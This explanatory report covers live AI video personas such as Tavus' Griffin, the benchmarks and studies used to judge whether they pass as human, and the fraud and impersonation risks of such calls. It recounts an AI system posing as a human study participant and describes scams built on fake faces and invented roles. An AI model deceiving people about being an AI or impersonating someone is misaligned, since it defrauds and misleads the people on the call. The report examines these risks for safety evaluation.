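# Why an AI system that could pass as human in live video may need safety work before public release

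## How an AI can hold a live video call

On 1 October 2026 Tavus, a San Francisco company that sells AI video characters to businesses, announced Griffin. The system watches, listens and talks on a live video call with no human operator. Tavus' *Griffin*, the announcement page, reports that 48% of the people who spoke with the system for a minute in a company study thought it was a real person. So far only a small group of chosen testers can use it, in a preview version called Griffin-Lite.

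Software that draws a talking face is much older than that. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) traces its development from Wav2Lip, which redraws the mouth in existing footage to fit a new soundtrack, through EMO and Hallo, which animate a whole portrait from audio, to VLOGGER, which adds the upper body and hands from a single picture. A live call is more demanding because the software must deliver frames at a steady rate and with little delay, before anyone knows what the next sentence will be.

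### Recordings, borrowed faces and live personas

Newspapers tend to call anything fake on a screen a deepfake, which hides a difference in who is doing the talking.

A pre-recorded deepfake is finished before anyone watches it, so it can't respond to viewers. In a video that circulated in March 2022, for example, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms.

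On a face-swap call, a human operator listens and answers while software puts someone else's face over theirs. Police in Baotou, in northern China, said in 2023 that a fraudster had tricked a businessman out of 4.3 million yuan by using his friend's face on a video call. The quality of the conversation depends on the operator's quick thinking, and each call takes up an operator's time.

A live AI persona has no human operator; a model produces the words, and software generates the voice and face during the call. *Voice agents with Realtime Video* (Primas, 2026) describes one at Theodore Roosevelt's presidential library, where visitors to a replica Oval Office ask questions of a moving, full-body Roosevelt and get spoken answers. Sidney Primas is a founder of LemonSlice, which supplies the video. He reports that President Trump spent ten minutes with the figure, though only a brief exchange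 was planned. A live persona need not deceive anyone, and visitors are unlikely to mistake this one for Roosevelt himself. But the same technology can show the face of a living person or an invented one, and the number of calls it can hold at once depends on computing power instead of staff.

An unexpected question will expose a recording immediately. It won't help detect a face-swap call, and it probably won't help much with a live persona that uses a modern language model.

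### The cascade, and where the time goes

Most live personas work as a cascade, a chain of separate programs in which each waits for the one before. Speech recognition turns the caller's speech into text, and another program detects whether the caller has finished or only paused. A language model then writes a reply, a speech synthesiser reads it out, and an avatar model moves a face in time with the sound.

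Each of these steps takes a fraction of a second. In *AVTR-1*, Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues (2026) drew up a reference time budget for a single reply, from the moment the caller stops talking to the first frame of the avatar's answer. They measured the avatar layer themselves, on software they built at the company Avaturn Live, and took most of the other values from a published budget for voice agents.

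| Stage | What happens | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Caller to server | Microphone capture, compression, network, buffering | 114 |
| Speech recognition | Speech becomes text, and software judges that the caller has finished | 300 |
| Language model | The first words of the reply appear | 650 |
| Sentence assembly | Enough text collects for the synthesiser to start | 20 |
| Speech synthesis | The first sound of the reply appears | 120 |
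| Avatar layer | A model animates the face to match the sound | 454 |
| Hops between servers | Data passes to the voice agent and back | 10 |
| Server to caller | Compression, network, buffering, loudspeaker | 89 |
| Total | | 1,757 |

The avatar layer's delay comes mostly from scheduling, since a good graphics card can draw the frames in much less time. The software works in blocks of 200 milliseconds, and for each block it also needs the next 205 milliseconds of sound. A new reply therefore waits up to 200 milliseconds for the next cycle to begin, then 5 to 205 milliseconds behind silent padding, then another 200 for its own block to come up. Rendering needs a further 100-millisecond head start. The total delay is at least 305 milliseconds and just under 705 at most. Kravtsov and colleagues measured averages of 390 and 454 milliseconds over ten exchanges with each of two commercial voice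 agents.

By a similar calculation, the avatar keeps talking for 305 to 505 milliseconds after the voice agent registers that the caller has interrupted, because the software must finish the block it has already started.

Working systems have been slower than this budget allows. In *VideoFDB*, Mazumdar, Park and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker NVIDIA built a benchmark from 237 clips of real two-person video calls. They played one side of each call to an AI system and recorded its response. They tested two cascades, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 for speech, with faces from the companies Anam and Keyframe. The median response took 2.84 seconds with Anam's face and 3.52 seconds with Keyframe's, while the people in the original calls took 0.9 seconds.

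### What gets lost on the way

Delay is the easier problem to see. The handovers also throw information away, and faster chips won't bring it back.

When a system converts speech to text, the language model receives only the transcript, which is the same whether the caller says "I'm fine" brightly or through tears. The model may not receive the caller's face either. Newer speech models accept video, but they typically sample it about once a second, which is too infrequent to follow a glance or a nod that lasts only a second or two. Mazumdar and colleagues tested seven such models with and without video, and adding video did not raise any model's overall score. One model, Mini-Omni2, responded to 87% of the clips by describing what it was shown instead of continuing the conversation.

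Video can help an AI tell whether someone who pauses has finished speaking. Mazumdar and colleagues give the example of someone who stops mid-sentence, looks away and raises their head. A person would wait, but software that works from sound alone may treat the silence as its turn and start talking.

People also respond while the other person is speaking, with nods, raised eyebrows and the "mm-hm" that linguists call backchannelling. An ordinary avatar model moves the face to match the avatar's own speech, so it has nothing to work from while the caller is speaking. The benchmark scores reflect this, with the two cascades further behind humans on whether nonverbal cues were appropriate and well timed (1.71 and 1.13, against 3.18) than on general fluency (3.48 and 3.43, against 4.42). A language model does the marking, so small differences on this scale mean little, but the gap on nonverbal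 cues is large.

Mazumdar and colleagues conclude that the cascade design rules out such cues. That seems right for the systems they tested but is probably too strong for every cascade, since they themselves suggest a way round the problem, an avatar layer that can move without speech to drive it. Kravtsov and colleagues published such a layer four months later. Their motion model takes in the caller's voice as well as the avatar's, so the face keeps reacting while the caller talks. They also tested whether these reactions were more than plausible fidgeting, and found that the caller's speech helped predict the avatar's movements, which it did not for ordinary talking-head generators. This test can't establish cause. The motion model also receives no video of the caller, and a separate program works out what the caller means, so the avatar can nod along but can't return a smile.

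### How Griffin differs

Griffin is full-duplex, meaning that it takes in the caller's sound and picture while it produces its own, much as a telephone carries both voices at once. The engineering figures below come from *首个通过“视频图灵测试”的模型来了* (2026), a report on Tavus' technical material by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技. It is the fullest account of the design from outside the company.

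The system has two main parts, one of which Tavus calls a continuous conversation engine. This engine constantly receives the caller's audio and video and reassesses the state of the conversation in "micro-turns" of less than a second. In each micro-turn, it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, give up the floor, murmur agreement, or stay quiet. It outputs control signals that specify the content and timing of a reply, as well as the posture, facial expression, gestures, emotion, and tone of voice.

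An audio-visual generation engine turns these signals into sound and pictures as they arrive. So although Tavus describes Griffin as one unified system, one part of it still passes signals to another. In a cascade, the language model passes on only text, and the later programs have to infer from it how the words should be delivered. Griffin's generator receives instructions about delivery along with the words. It also receives instructions while the caller is speaking, so it can respond with just a nod when that is appropriate.

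In one Tavus demonstration, a man mentions that he has been promoted, and the on-screen character's face and voice react before he finishes the sentence. In another, a man soldering a circuit board goes quiet, and the system stays quiet until the next step is due. Tavus selected these demonstrations, so they are weak evidence of how often the system fails. The VideoFDB result is better evidence, because NVIDIA scores the recordings that developers submit. Griffin-Lite scored 2.83 for nonverbal cues, well above the better cascade's 1.71 and somewhat below the human 3.18, so the design appears to work as Tavus intended.

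The generator makes the voice and the picture with separate models. For the voice, Tavus wrote its own audio codec, a program that compresses and decompresses sound. It reduces each second of audio from 48,000 samples to 100 frames of 40 numbers each, a twelfth as many values, and can play sound back in packets as short as 10 milliseconds. A diffusion model, which produces its output by cleaning up random noise, generates speech in that compressed form. A second diffusion model makes the video in three clean-up steps per block of video, while slower systems take dozens.

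In a long call, small errors compound because each block of video is the starting point for the next, and a face can gradually become distorted. Primas showed a clip in which this happens to a speaker partway through an introduction. Tavus addresses the problem with a training sequence that ends with "self-forcing", in which the generator trains on its own flawed output instead of clean footage.

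### What the figures mean on a call

Griffin-Lite produces 720p video at 25 frames a second. A decent laptop camera delivers about the same on a work call, so neither sharpness nor smoothness would reveal that the video is generated. The software generates the whole frame, not only a face. 张 (2026), in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, notes that the background, the shadows and even the movement of a chair change along with the figure.

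The video comes in chunks of eight frames, or 320 milliseconds. A change of expression presumably can't start until the next chunk, so a reaction might start up to a third of a second late.

The average delay from audio in to video out is 0.43 seconds on an H100, a data-centre chip from NVIDIA. Griffin takes longer than this to answer a caller. Its median response time on VideoFDB was 1.89 seconds, roughly twice the human figure, so a caller will wait noticeably longer for a reply than with a person. The faster of the two cascades took about a second longer than Griffin. DeepTech also repeats the claim that 0.43 seconds is half the delay of the fastest published alternative. That appears to conflict with Tavus' product pages, which advertise 134 milliseconds from audio to video for Phoenix-4.5, the face model in its existing service, though the two numbers presumably measure different things.

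Griffin can copy a voice from about ten seconds of recorded speech and make a face from one photograph. For many people, a voicemail greeting and a profile picture would be enough. In early 2024, Tavus' software still needed two minutes of video to make a digital double of a person.

### Who else offers live personas

Griffin is not on sale. In early December 2026 Tavus still listed it as "coming soon". The company sells its older cascade, which combines a perception model (Raven), a model for conversational timing (Sparrow) and a face model (Phoenix). According to DeepTech, more than 150,000 developers and businesses use that platform. They use it for job interviews, sales calls, training and customer service.

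Tavus' comparison pages list HeyGen, Anam, LemonSlice, D-ID and Synthesia among its competitors, though the companies' products differ. LemonSlice provides only the visual layer. Its software animates a single photograph or cartoon, and customers supply the language model and usually the voice. According to Primas, the Roosevelt figure runs for eight hours without a reset. Primas also admits that the avatars still feel awkward, partly because they show no emotional response while listening, a weakness that also showed up in other cascades on the benchmark. Primas predicts in the talk that end-to-end models, which take in a caller's video and sound and generate the avatar's, will reach the market within two or three years. Griffin is in preview and not yet for sale, so that forecast could be about right or much too slow.

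Few prices are easy to find. *Keyframe Labs* (Radia and Radia) offers live video characters at $0.06 a minute, or $3.60 an hour. LemonSlice gives no figure, but Primas says customers pay roughly what they would for an audio model. These statements come from sellers and describe the cheap end of the market, and customers may have to pay for the language model separately.

The amount of computing behind these services varies widely. Runway Characters, from the video-generation company Runway, runs on a model with 57 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. gen-ai.news' *Real-Time Video at Batch Size One* (2026) reports that Runway cut the hardware needed to generate its video live at 24 frames a second from eight H100 chips to four. Since the system handles each request separately instead of in groups, each conversation seems to need four of these very expensive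 chips.

### What anyone can download

AVTR-1, by contrast, is small and free to download. Its motion model has 153 million parameters, and the release includes the trained weights, the rendering software and the server program, under licences that differ by component. It animates a single portrait. It keeps up with live video on an RTX 3070, a gaming card from 2020, with about a tenth of its speed to spare, but is slightly too slow on a plain RTX 4060. Training took about 35 hours on one data-centre chip. The release does not include the 926 hours of recorded conversation used for training, which would be harder for a newcomer to replace than the computing time.

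The user sees a head and face that move, but the body does not gesture. The speech has to come from another system, and the release includes connections to OpenAI's and Cartesia's commercial voice services. The release's total time of 1.76 seconds is no worse than Griffin-Lite's median of 1.89 seconds, but the total is a sum of typical values and the median was measured on test clips, so the figures don't show that the two are equally fast.

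Researchers are also moving towards generating voice and picture together. *Hallo-Live* (April 2026) generates both from text in a continuous stream. *OmniMate* (July 2026) adds gestures and background sounds, and aims to keep the same face and voice over many turns of conversation. *Omni-LiveAvatar* (August 2026) produces stretches of about a minute in real time on a single H200, a somewhat newer data-centre chip. Its training process made it 33 times faster than the model it came from. All three papers address the generating half of the problem, and published research on that half is now fairly close to what Tavus describes.

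The conversational half is more uneven. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, compared downloadable full-duplex voice models in March. NVIDIA's PersonaPlex scored 91.0% on a test of turn-taking and interruptions, against 61.0% for the older Moshi. But another NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3 VoiceChat, which Artificial Analysis rated as the best balance of conversational timing and intelligence, scored only 29.2% on a test of spoken reasoning. Models of this sort can handle turn-taking well but reason poorly. To address this in live personas generally, Primas suggests having one model handle the face-to-face exchange and consult a stronger language model for reasoning.

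In the spring, MiniCPM-o 4.5, a downloadable model, scored 3.40 on the perception half of VideoFDB, which tests how well a system takes in sight and sound together. That was higher than every Google and OpenAI system in the test. Its median response took 0.72 seconds, helped by running on the researchers' own machines instead of a company's servers. Griffin-Lite has since scored 3.73 on perception.

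In May, Mazumdar and colleagues knew of no publicly available system that was full-duplex in sound and picture. The downloadable components have improved since then, and a capable hobbyist could probably connect MiniCPM-o to a face like AVTR-1's without much trouble. The result would still be a cascade, with a face that reacts to the caller's voice but not their expression. A free equivalent of Griffin would need its speech and face models to control timing, posture and tone jointly, and none of these releases provides that.

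## What it means to pass as human, and how it is tested

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. People have often treated this forecast as a pass mark.

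Live video doesn't have even an informal pass mark. In a Chinese news report on the Griffin launch, *新AI模型Griffin-Lite在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, 杨 (2026) explains that a system passes if a considerable proportion of people take it for human within a short time. These terms are loose enough that almost any result could satisfy them.

A stricter definition is that a system passes a test if judges call it human as often as they call real people human under the same conditions. The conditions are who the judges are, how long they talk, what the experimenter tells them beforehand, and what question they answer afterwards. Changing any of these can greatly change the pass rate. The definition also requires a comparison group of calls between real people, which Tavus' study of Griffin-Lite lacked.

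### Not suspecting, guessing human, and failing to tell

People use "passing" for at least three different outcomes. The least demanding is that the caller never wonders whether the other party is a machine. Hardly anyone wonders this on an ordinary video call, so a lack of suspicion is partly due to habit.

Passing as human is harder for the system if someone asks callers afterwards whether they spoke to a human or an AI, because the question will make some callers who suspected nothing think back and change their minds.

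In the most demanding test, callers know in advance that they may be talking to a machine and do their best to find out. The system passes if they do no better than guessing. A warned caller can ask the figure on screen to stand up or hold a hand in front of its face, which someone expecting a fellow participant would have no reason to do.

A system could do well on the first of these and badly on the last, but public discussion tends to conflate them. In Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth takes Tavus' claim to mean that people "cannot tell the difference" between Griffin and a real person, which would be the most demanding version. Tavus tested the middle one, under conditions that made it easier.

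None of these outcomes shows that a machine thinks, which is the subject of most arguments about the Turing test. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) argues that the ability to deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human is worth measuring for its own sake, because "counterfeit humans" could affect jobs, misinformation and trust between real people. It also lists the judge's skill and experience among the factors that affect the result.

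### The Griffin-Lite study

SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, describes the procedure in detail in *ИИ научился притворяться человеком* (2026). Tavus recruited people in the United States and Europe through an independent research platform. It told them they would talk with another participant for one minute about their plans and hopes for the year. They instead talked with Griffin-Lite, which presented as a woman, and nobody mentioned AI to them.

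After the call, participants summarised what their partner had said. They rated how natural and smooth the conversation felt, how much they trusted their partner, and whether they felt listened to. The survey asked only at the end whether they had thought their partner might be an AI, so the question could not raise suspicion before they gave the other ratings. Tavus told all participants the truth after the experiment.

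Of the 54 people who spoke with Griffin-Lite, 26 (48%) judged it to be human. When Tavus ran the same procedure with its older cascade, 1 of 41 people (2.4%) judged that system to be human. People who took Griffin-Lite for a human were about as confident in their answer as those who recognised it as an AI, averaging 79% and 81% respectively.

SecurityLab also reports that more than half of the 54 participants never considered during the call that they might be talking to an AI. That is at least 28 people, but only 26 judged Griffin-Lite human, so at least two suspected nothing during the call and still answered "AI" when asked. The number may be higher, since some of the 26 could have had doubts and dismissed them.

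Suspicion mostly arose within the first 20 seconds. Something near the start, such as the first slow reply, may give the system away, and anyone who misses or dismisses it then settles into the conversation. If so, a longer call might not expose the system much more often. But a 60-second call leaves little time for later doubts, so the timing is weak evidence about what would happen after ten minutes.

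Several features of the study probably raised the pass rate. Tavus had told callers that Griffin was another participant, which its research page understates by saying they spoke with it "not knowing what it was". The topic was easy small talk, and one minute allows only a few exchanges. Other features may have lowered the rate. The final question invited people to reconsider, and regulars on research platforms may be quicker than most to suspect a trick. It is hard to say how far these effects cancel out, but telling callers to expect a person probably had the largest effect.

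### How much can 54 people show?

With samples this small, the percentages are rough. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that fits an observed proportion. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of people, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, then the two ends of the range are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 26 out of 54, this gives about 35% to 61%, so Griffin-Lite may fool anywhere from about a third to about three in five such callers. For 1 out of 41, it gives about 0.4% to 13%. The simpler textbook formula would put the lower end of this second range below zero, which is impossible.

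The evidence for an improvement over the older system is much stronger. If both systems had the same pass rate, the chance of a gap this large in Griffin-Lite's favour would be less than one in a million. The true difference is probably between 29 and 59 percentage points. If Tavus recruited the two groups at different times or from different pools, that could explain some of the gap, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

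Tavus' announcement states that previous systems passed at most 2% of the time. That figure is too precise for one success in 41 attempts, since the true rate could plausibly be several times higher. The result also fits poorly with Tavus' own advertising. On 10 September, three weeks before the Griffin launch, the company promoted Phoenix-4.5, the older system's face model, as the closest AI had ever come to passing the Turing test face to face.

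### Why 48% is not a coin toss

A pass rate of 48%, though close to chance, does not by itself show that callers were unable to tell a person from a machine. That would also require knowing how often they say "human" after speaking to a real person, and DeepTech深科技 points out that Tavus had no blind control group of calls with real people. Because all 54 callers spoke to a machine, the test would count someone who always says "human" as fooled and someone who always says "AI" as an excellent detector.

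Suppose callers in the same set-up would judge a real person to be human 90% of the time. They would then say "human" in 90 of 100 calls with people and 48 of 100 calls with Griffin-Lite. They would be right in 90 + 52 = 142 of the 200 calls, or 71%, compared with about 100 calls for someone tossing a coin.

The table repeats this calculation for other assumed baselines. The last column estimates how often callers would correctly identify the person in Turing's original format, with the person and the machine side by side. It uses a standard model from signal detection theory, which assumes that callers' impressions of how human their partner seemed follow bell curves of equal width for people and for the machine. The share of correct choices is Φ((*z*ₕ − *z*ₘ)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z*ₕ and *z*ₘ are the normal scores for the rates at which callers answer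 "human" about people and about the machine.

| Assumed share of real people judged human | Correct answers in an even mix of calls | Correct choices side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 59% | 63% |
| 80% | 66% | 73% |
| 90% | 71% | 83% |
| 98% | 75% | 93% |

Only the first row matches chance, and it would require callers to mistake real people for machines more than half the time. The 67% in the second row comes from a text experiment, described below, in which judges knew they might be chatting with an AI. Callers who expect a person and see a real one should recognise people more often than that, so a baseline of 90% or more seems likely. On this model, Griffin-Lite would meet Turing's 70% figure only if callers recognised real people less than about 76% of the time.

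The baseline also affects whether callers' confidence was justified. With a baseline of 90% and an even mix of calls, a "human" verdict would be right about 65% of the time and an "AI" verdict about 84%. Callers who said "human" with 79% confidence would therefore be overconfident, while the confidence of those who said "AI" would be about right.

A system that about half of unsuspecting callers accept as human for a minute could still do plenty of damage, even if careful judges would usually catch it. But Tavus has evidence only that about half of these callers believed it, which doesn't establish that people can't tell it from a human.

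### What VideoFDB adds

Tavus' other main piece of evidence is its score on VideoFDB, the benchmark that Mazumdar and colleagues built at NVIDIA. The 237 clips show 130 English speakers in the United States and Canada, and the median clip lasts 46 seconds. NVIDIA uses 226 of them for scoring and set aside the other 11 as public examples. Each clip centres on one of 11 kinds of behaviour, most of them nonverbal:

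- pausing mid-turn, or looking away while thinking
- coughing, scratching or adjusting one's hair
- interrupting, by gesture or aloud
- nodding along, or murmuring agreement
- laughing, showing an emotion, or mirroring someone else's
- handing over the turn to speak

To prepare a system's reply for marking, speech software transcribes it with a time for each word, and two other models write descriptions of the picture and the sound. GPT-4o, a language model, then uses this text to give marks from 0 to 5 according to a rubric for the kind of behaviour being tested. For example, the system should stay quiet when someone pauses to think, and it fails the timing check if it speaks for more than a second, unless it only murmurs agreement. When Mazumdar and colleagues checked the marking with three different language models, any two of them gave marks within one point of each other 77% to 89% of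 the time.

There are two tracks. The perception track tests whether the system reacts sensibly to what the caller does. Griffin-Lite scored 3.73 on it, and the people in the original calls scored 4.20. The generation track tests the system's own expressions and responses. Griffin-Lite scored 3.83, people scored 3.92, and the next best system, a cascade with Anam's face, scored 2.80. Tavus' statement that Griffin is "37% ahead of the next best AI" appears to come from the ratio of 3.83 to 2.80. A ratio on a scale like this means little, but the lead is substantial.

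The generation score is the average of three marks that differ a good deal. Griffin-Lite scored 4.40 for matching the caller's mood, higher than the human 4.14. It scored 2.83 for nonverbal cues, which is below the human 3.18 but within the margin of error that Mazumdar and colleagues give for people. Its third mark, for fluency, is about 4.26, compared with the human 4.42, if the overall figure is a plain average, as it is for the other systems.

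A score of 3.83 out of 3.92 doesn't mean the system is "98% human", because the benchmark doesn't measure whether anyone would believe in the character. GPT-4o judges from written descriptions rather than the video, so a shimmer around the hair or a slightly metallic voice could immediately give the system away to a caller without affecting its score, unless a description mentioned it.

The rubric also rewards suitable behaviour, which doesn't require a human appearance. A cartoon fox that nodded and laughed at the right moments could score well without fooling anyone. Griffin-Lite scored higher than humans for mood, 4.40 against 4.14, but that doesn't show that it seems more human than people do. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes a set of Turing-like tests, with 1,916 human judges, that distinguished between suitable behaviour and seeming human. A system can give wrong answers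 in a very human way, or right answers in a way that no person would.

VideoFDB is also limited to short recorded exchanges. The person in the clip was reacting to someone else, so they can't look puzzled at an odd reply from the system or ask about it. The exchanges are too short to show problems that build up over several minutes.

The scores still suggest that Griffin-Lite times its reactions much better than the cascades do, which is presumably part of why so many more callers accepted it than accepted Tavus' older system. They also show that its replies take about twice as long as a person's, which is a likely giveaway.

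### What text chats have shown

Researchers have run more careful versions of the test in text, which is cheaper. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, gave each participant a five-minute conversation with either a person or an AI, then asked which it was. This is fairly close to Tavus' design, except that participants knew they might be talking to an AI and some of them spoke to a person.

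In "People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test", judges rated GPT-4 as human 54% of the time, real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. Despite the paper's title, the gap between 54% and 67% means that judges could distinguish GPT-4 from a human to some extent. Without the human group, 54% would have looked like a clear pass. ELIZA's 22% shows how often unsure judges can label even a very crude program human.

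Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used a format closer to Turing's own. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, knowing there was one of each, and then chose which was human. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. They chose LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, ELIZA 23% and GPT-4o 21%. Because every judge compared the machine directly with a person, random guessing would give 50% in this experiment, and GPT-4.5 did considerably better than that.

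The winning results depended on the instructions given to the models. According to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, the researchers told the models to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that performance dropped sharply without this persona. A pass rate therefore measures a model together with its instructions. For a video system, the choice of face, voice and role may matter as much, and a customer could find a more convincing combination than the one the developer tested.

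| Test | What judges expected | Length | Human comparison | Judged human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavus, video | Another participant | 1 minute | None | Griffin-Lite 48%, older system 2.4% |
| Jones and colleagues, text | A person or an AI | 5 minutes | Separate conversations | GPT-4 54%, ELIZA 22%, people 67% |
| Jones and Bergen, text | One person and one AI | 5 minutes | Side by side | GPT-4.5 73%, LLaMa 56%, ELIZA 23%, GPT-4o 21% |

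The figures in the last column are not comparable from row to row, so Griffin-Lite's 48% is not evidence that it is worse at passing than GPT-4 or better than GPT-4o.

Other text studies have gone against the machine. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) ran a three-player game with GPT-4, following Turing's original instructions as closely as they could. Only one participant mistook the model for the human, and they concluded that claims of passing were premature. This doesn't refute Jones and Bergen, because GPT-4 is older than GPT-4.5 and the rules were different, but it shows how much the outcome can depend on the test's design. Temtsin and colleagues include the length of the game among the things a proper test has to control.

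*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) adds some evidence from outside English. The researchers expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and three judges remained undecided. Subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the total number of games gives a score of 0.03, where zero is chance. The model met the researchers' preregistered criterion for passing.

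However, thirty-six games are too few to establish that people can only guess. Based on the published spread, the true score could be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.36, and at the upper end, judges would be right roughly twice as often as they were wrong. Judges also became more willing to commit to an answer as the games went on, but their accuracy barely changed. They were undecided in 24% of all the assessments they gave during the games but in only 8% of their final ones.

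### Cloned voices and deepfake video

Live text tests leave out the face and the voice, and experiments with recordings fill some of that gap. The listeners or viewers usually know that some clips are fake and try to spot them, but they can't ask questions. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) calls this a "static" test, because the judge can consider only what the other party happened to say.

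In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Kimberly Mai and colleagues played real and synthetic speech in English or Mandarin to 529 people. Listeners spotted the fakes 73% of the time, with no difference between the languages. Hearing examples of fake speech beforehand improved their results only slightly.

Later synthetic voices are harder to detect. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid report that listeners who heard a clone next to a recording of the real speaker took the two for the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, listeners correctly identified the clones only about 60% of the time. The first result matters for impersonating a particular person and the second for passing as human in general, and a voice can succeed at one without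 the other.

Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled the results of 56 papers in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024). Average accuracy was about 57% for video and 62% for audio, and neither was reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. The clips ranged from crude to excellent, so the averages don't apply to any particular system. Most of the studies also predate current generators, and people would probably do worse now.

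Nils Köbis and colleagues, in *Fooled twice* (2021), found that viewers tended to mistake fakes for genuine videos more often than the reverse, and that they overestimated their ability to tell the two apart. Neither a warning about the problem nor a cash reward for accuracy helped. The callers in Tavus' study fit this pattern, since they were 79% confident in their mistaken verdicts.

Unlike these viewers, a live caller can interrupt, change the subject or ask for a gesture. But they also have to keep up their own side of the conversation and can't replay a suspicious moment. Nobody has shown whether, on balance, this makes a system like Griffin easier or harder to spot. Human performance is also a poor guide to how well software detectors work.

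### The test a safety reviewer would want

Someone deciding whether to release such a system would want to know much more than Tavus' study shows, and finding most of it out would take money and time more than new methods.

The first addition should be a human control group. The researchers would randomly assign callers to Griffin or a real person, and send the real person's video through the same compression at the same resolution so that picture quality doesn't reveal which is which. Tavus has already run a blind comparison for *Avatar Arena* (2026), in which each participant made one call to Tavus' system and one to Anam's, and learned which was which only after handing in their answers. The company also wrote down its rules for excluding participants before it collected data. A human group would fit into the same procedure.

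A comparison group of callers who speak to real people wouldn't have to be large to be informative. If callers recognise real people 90% of the time, 54 callers would be enough to show a clear difference from 48%. Showing that there is no important difference takes far more people. To have an 80% chance of showing that two rates near 50% are within ten percentage points of each other, the researchers would need about 430 people in each group. For rates near 90%, they would need about 155 in each group.

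The briefing should vary as well. One group would expect an ordinary participant, as in Tavus' study. Another would know that some calls involve an AI, and a third would know this and earn a bonus for a correct answer. Comparing the three would show how much a warning protects people, which matters for any policy that relies on public awareness. Only the warned groups could have a button to press when they become suspicious, because giving one to the unwarned group would itself be a warning.

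The tests should include calls of one minute, ten minutes and perhaps half an hour. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual safety tests, which look at single responses, miss effects that build up through repeated contact. It cites evidence that models sometimes express human-like desires only after several turns. Longer calls could lower Griffin's pass rate if the system contradicts itself or its facial features gradually change, but they could also raise it if callers grow comfortable and stop checking whether they are talking to a person.

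Ibrahim and colleagues also object to tests that assume a single "universal" user. Older people are an obvious gap in the testing. Only about a tenth of the speakers in VideoFDB were 60 or over, and that benchmark measures the system's behaviour, not whether older people think it is human. A reviewer would want separate results for older callers, for people with poor sight or hearing, and for people who rarely use video calls, with enough participants in each group to detect a difference. A reviewer would also want separate results for each language. Success in Finnish text chat suggests that speaking a smaller language does little to protect people from being fooled, but speech adds accents and timing, which systems may handle less well outside English.

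Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring both how people behave on a call and the verdicts they give afterwards. Their behaviour matters more. Researchers could have the character ask for a small favour or some harmless personal information, and count how many callers agree. This would involve deceiving participants, so it would need ethical review and a full explanation afterwards. Tavus did provide such an explanation.

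The test would also have to be repeated. Tavus says that a more powerful model will follow Griffin-Lite, so the 48% is for a weaker system than the one the company intends to release widely. Every caller in the study also met a stranger, with no memory of the real face and voice to compare with what they saw and heard, so the result doesn't show whether Griffin could pass as a colleague or a brother. Testing that would need a separate experiment, with the consent of the people whose likenesses it used.

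## Impersonation and fraud on live video

A caller can falsely claim to be a particular real person, to be human, or to hold a particular job. Posing as a real person includes claiming to be human, but an AI system can also claim to be human without posing as anyone real.

### Three false claims

Impersonation means claiming to be a particular real person. Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a meeting in which fraudsters impersonated the country's prime minister, Lawrence Wong. Because Wong is a real person, a guest who had doubts could have checked with his office.

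Griffin-Lite made only the second claim when it posed as a fellow participant in Tavus' study.

The third claim is to hold a role, such as recruiter, doctor or bank officer. *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Dupré, 2026) describes emails from June Barton, a fake publicist seeking coverage for a real wellness app. Barton's headshot carried the mark of a website that generates faces, and the email domain led to Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm with a roster of such characters. The app's founder told Dupré that he had not known about them. Barton existed only in email, but a live AI persona could do the same job on a video call.

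People often cooperate because of the role a caller claims to have. An AI that discloses it is an AI can still falsely claim to work for someone's bank, so disclosure prevents deception about being human but not about the role. If the caller poses as an invented person, the target cannot phone that person to check and has to contact the supposed employer instead.

### Why people treat a live call as proof

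A forger can prepare a photograph or a signature in advance, but a video call also requires answers to whatever the other person happens to say. Until a few years ago, faking one meant finding somebody who looked and sounded right and could hold a conversation in character. This was so much trouble that people could safely treat a familiar face on a call as proof, and several routines came to depend on it:

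- Finance staff who doubt an emailed payment request may join a call with the person who seems to have sent it.
- Some banks open accounts remotely by having new customers show their face and an identity document to a camera.
- Employers hire remote staff they have met only in video interviews.
- People who meet online ask for a video call to make sure the other person matches the photographs.
- Relatives who get a desperate plea for money rely on recognising a face or a voice.

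In most of these routines, the call settles any doubts. A fake that goes undetected during the call does more damage than one that appears earlier, because the target then stops checking.

Face swaps and cloned voices had already made a person's appearance and voice less reliable evidence of identity on a video call, and a live AI persona can now fake the conversation as well.

### Faked meetings

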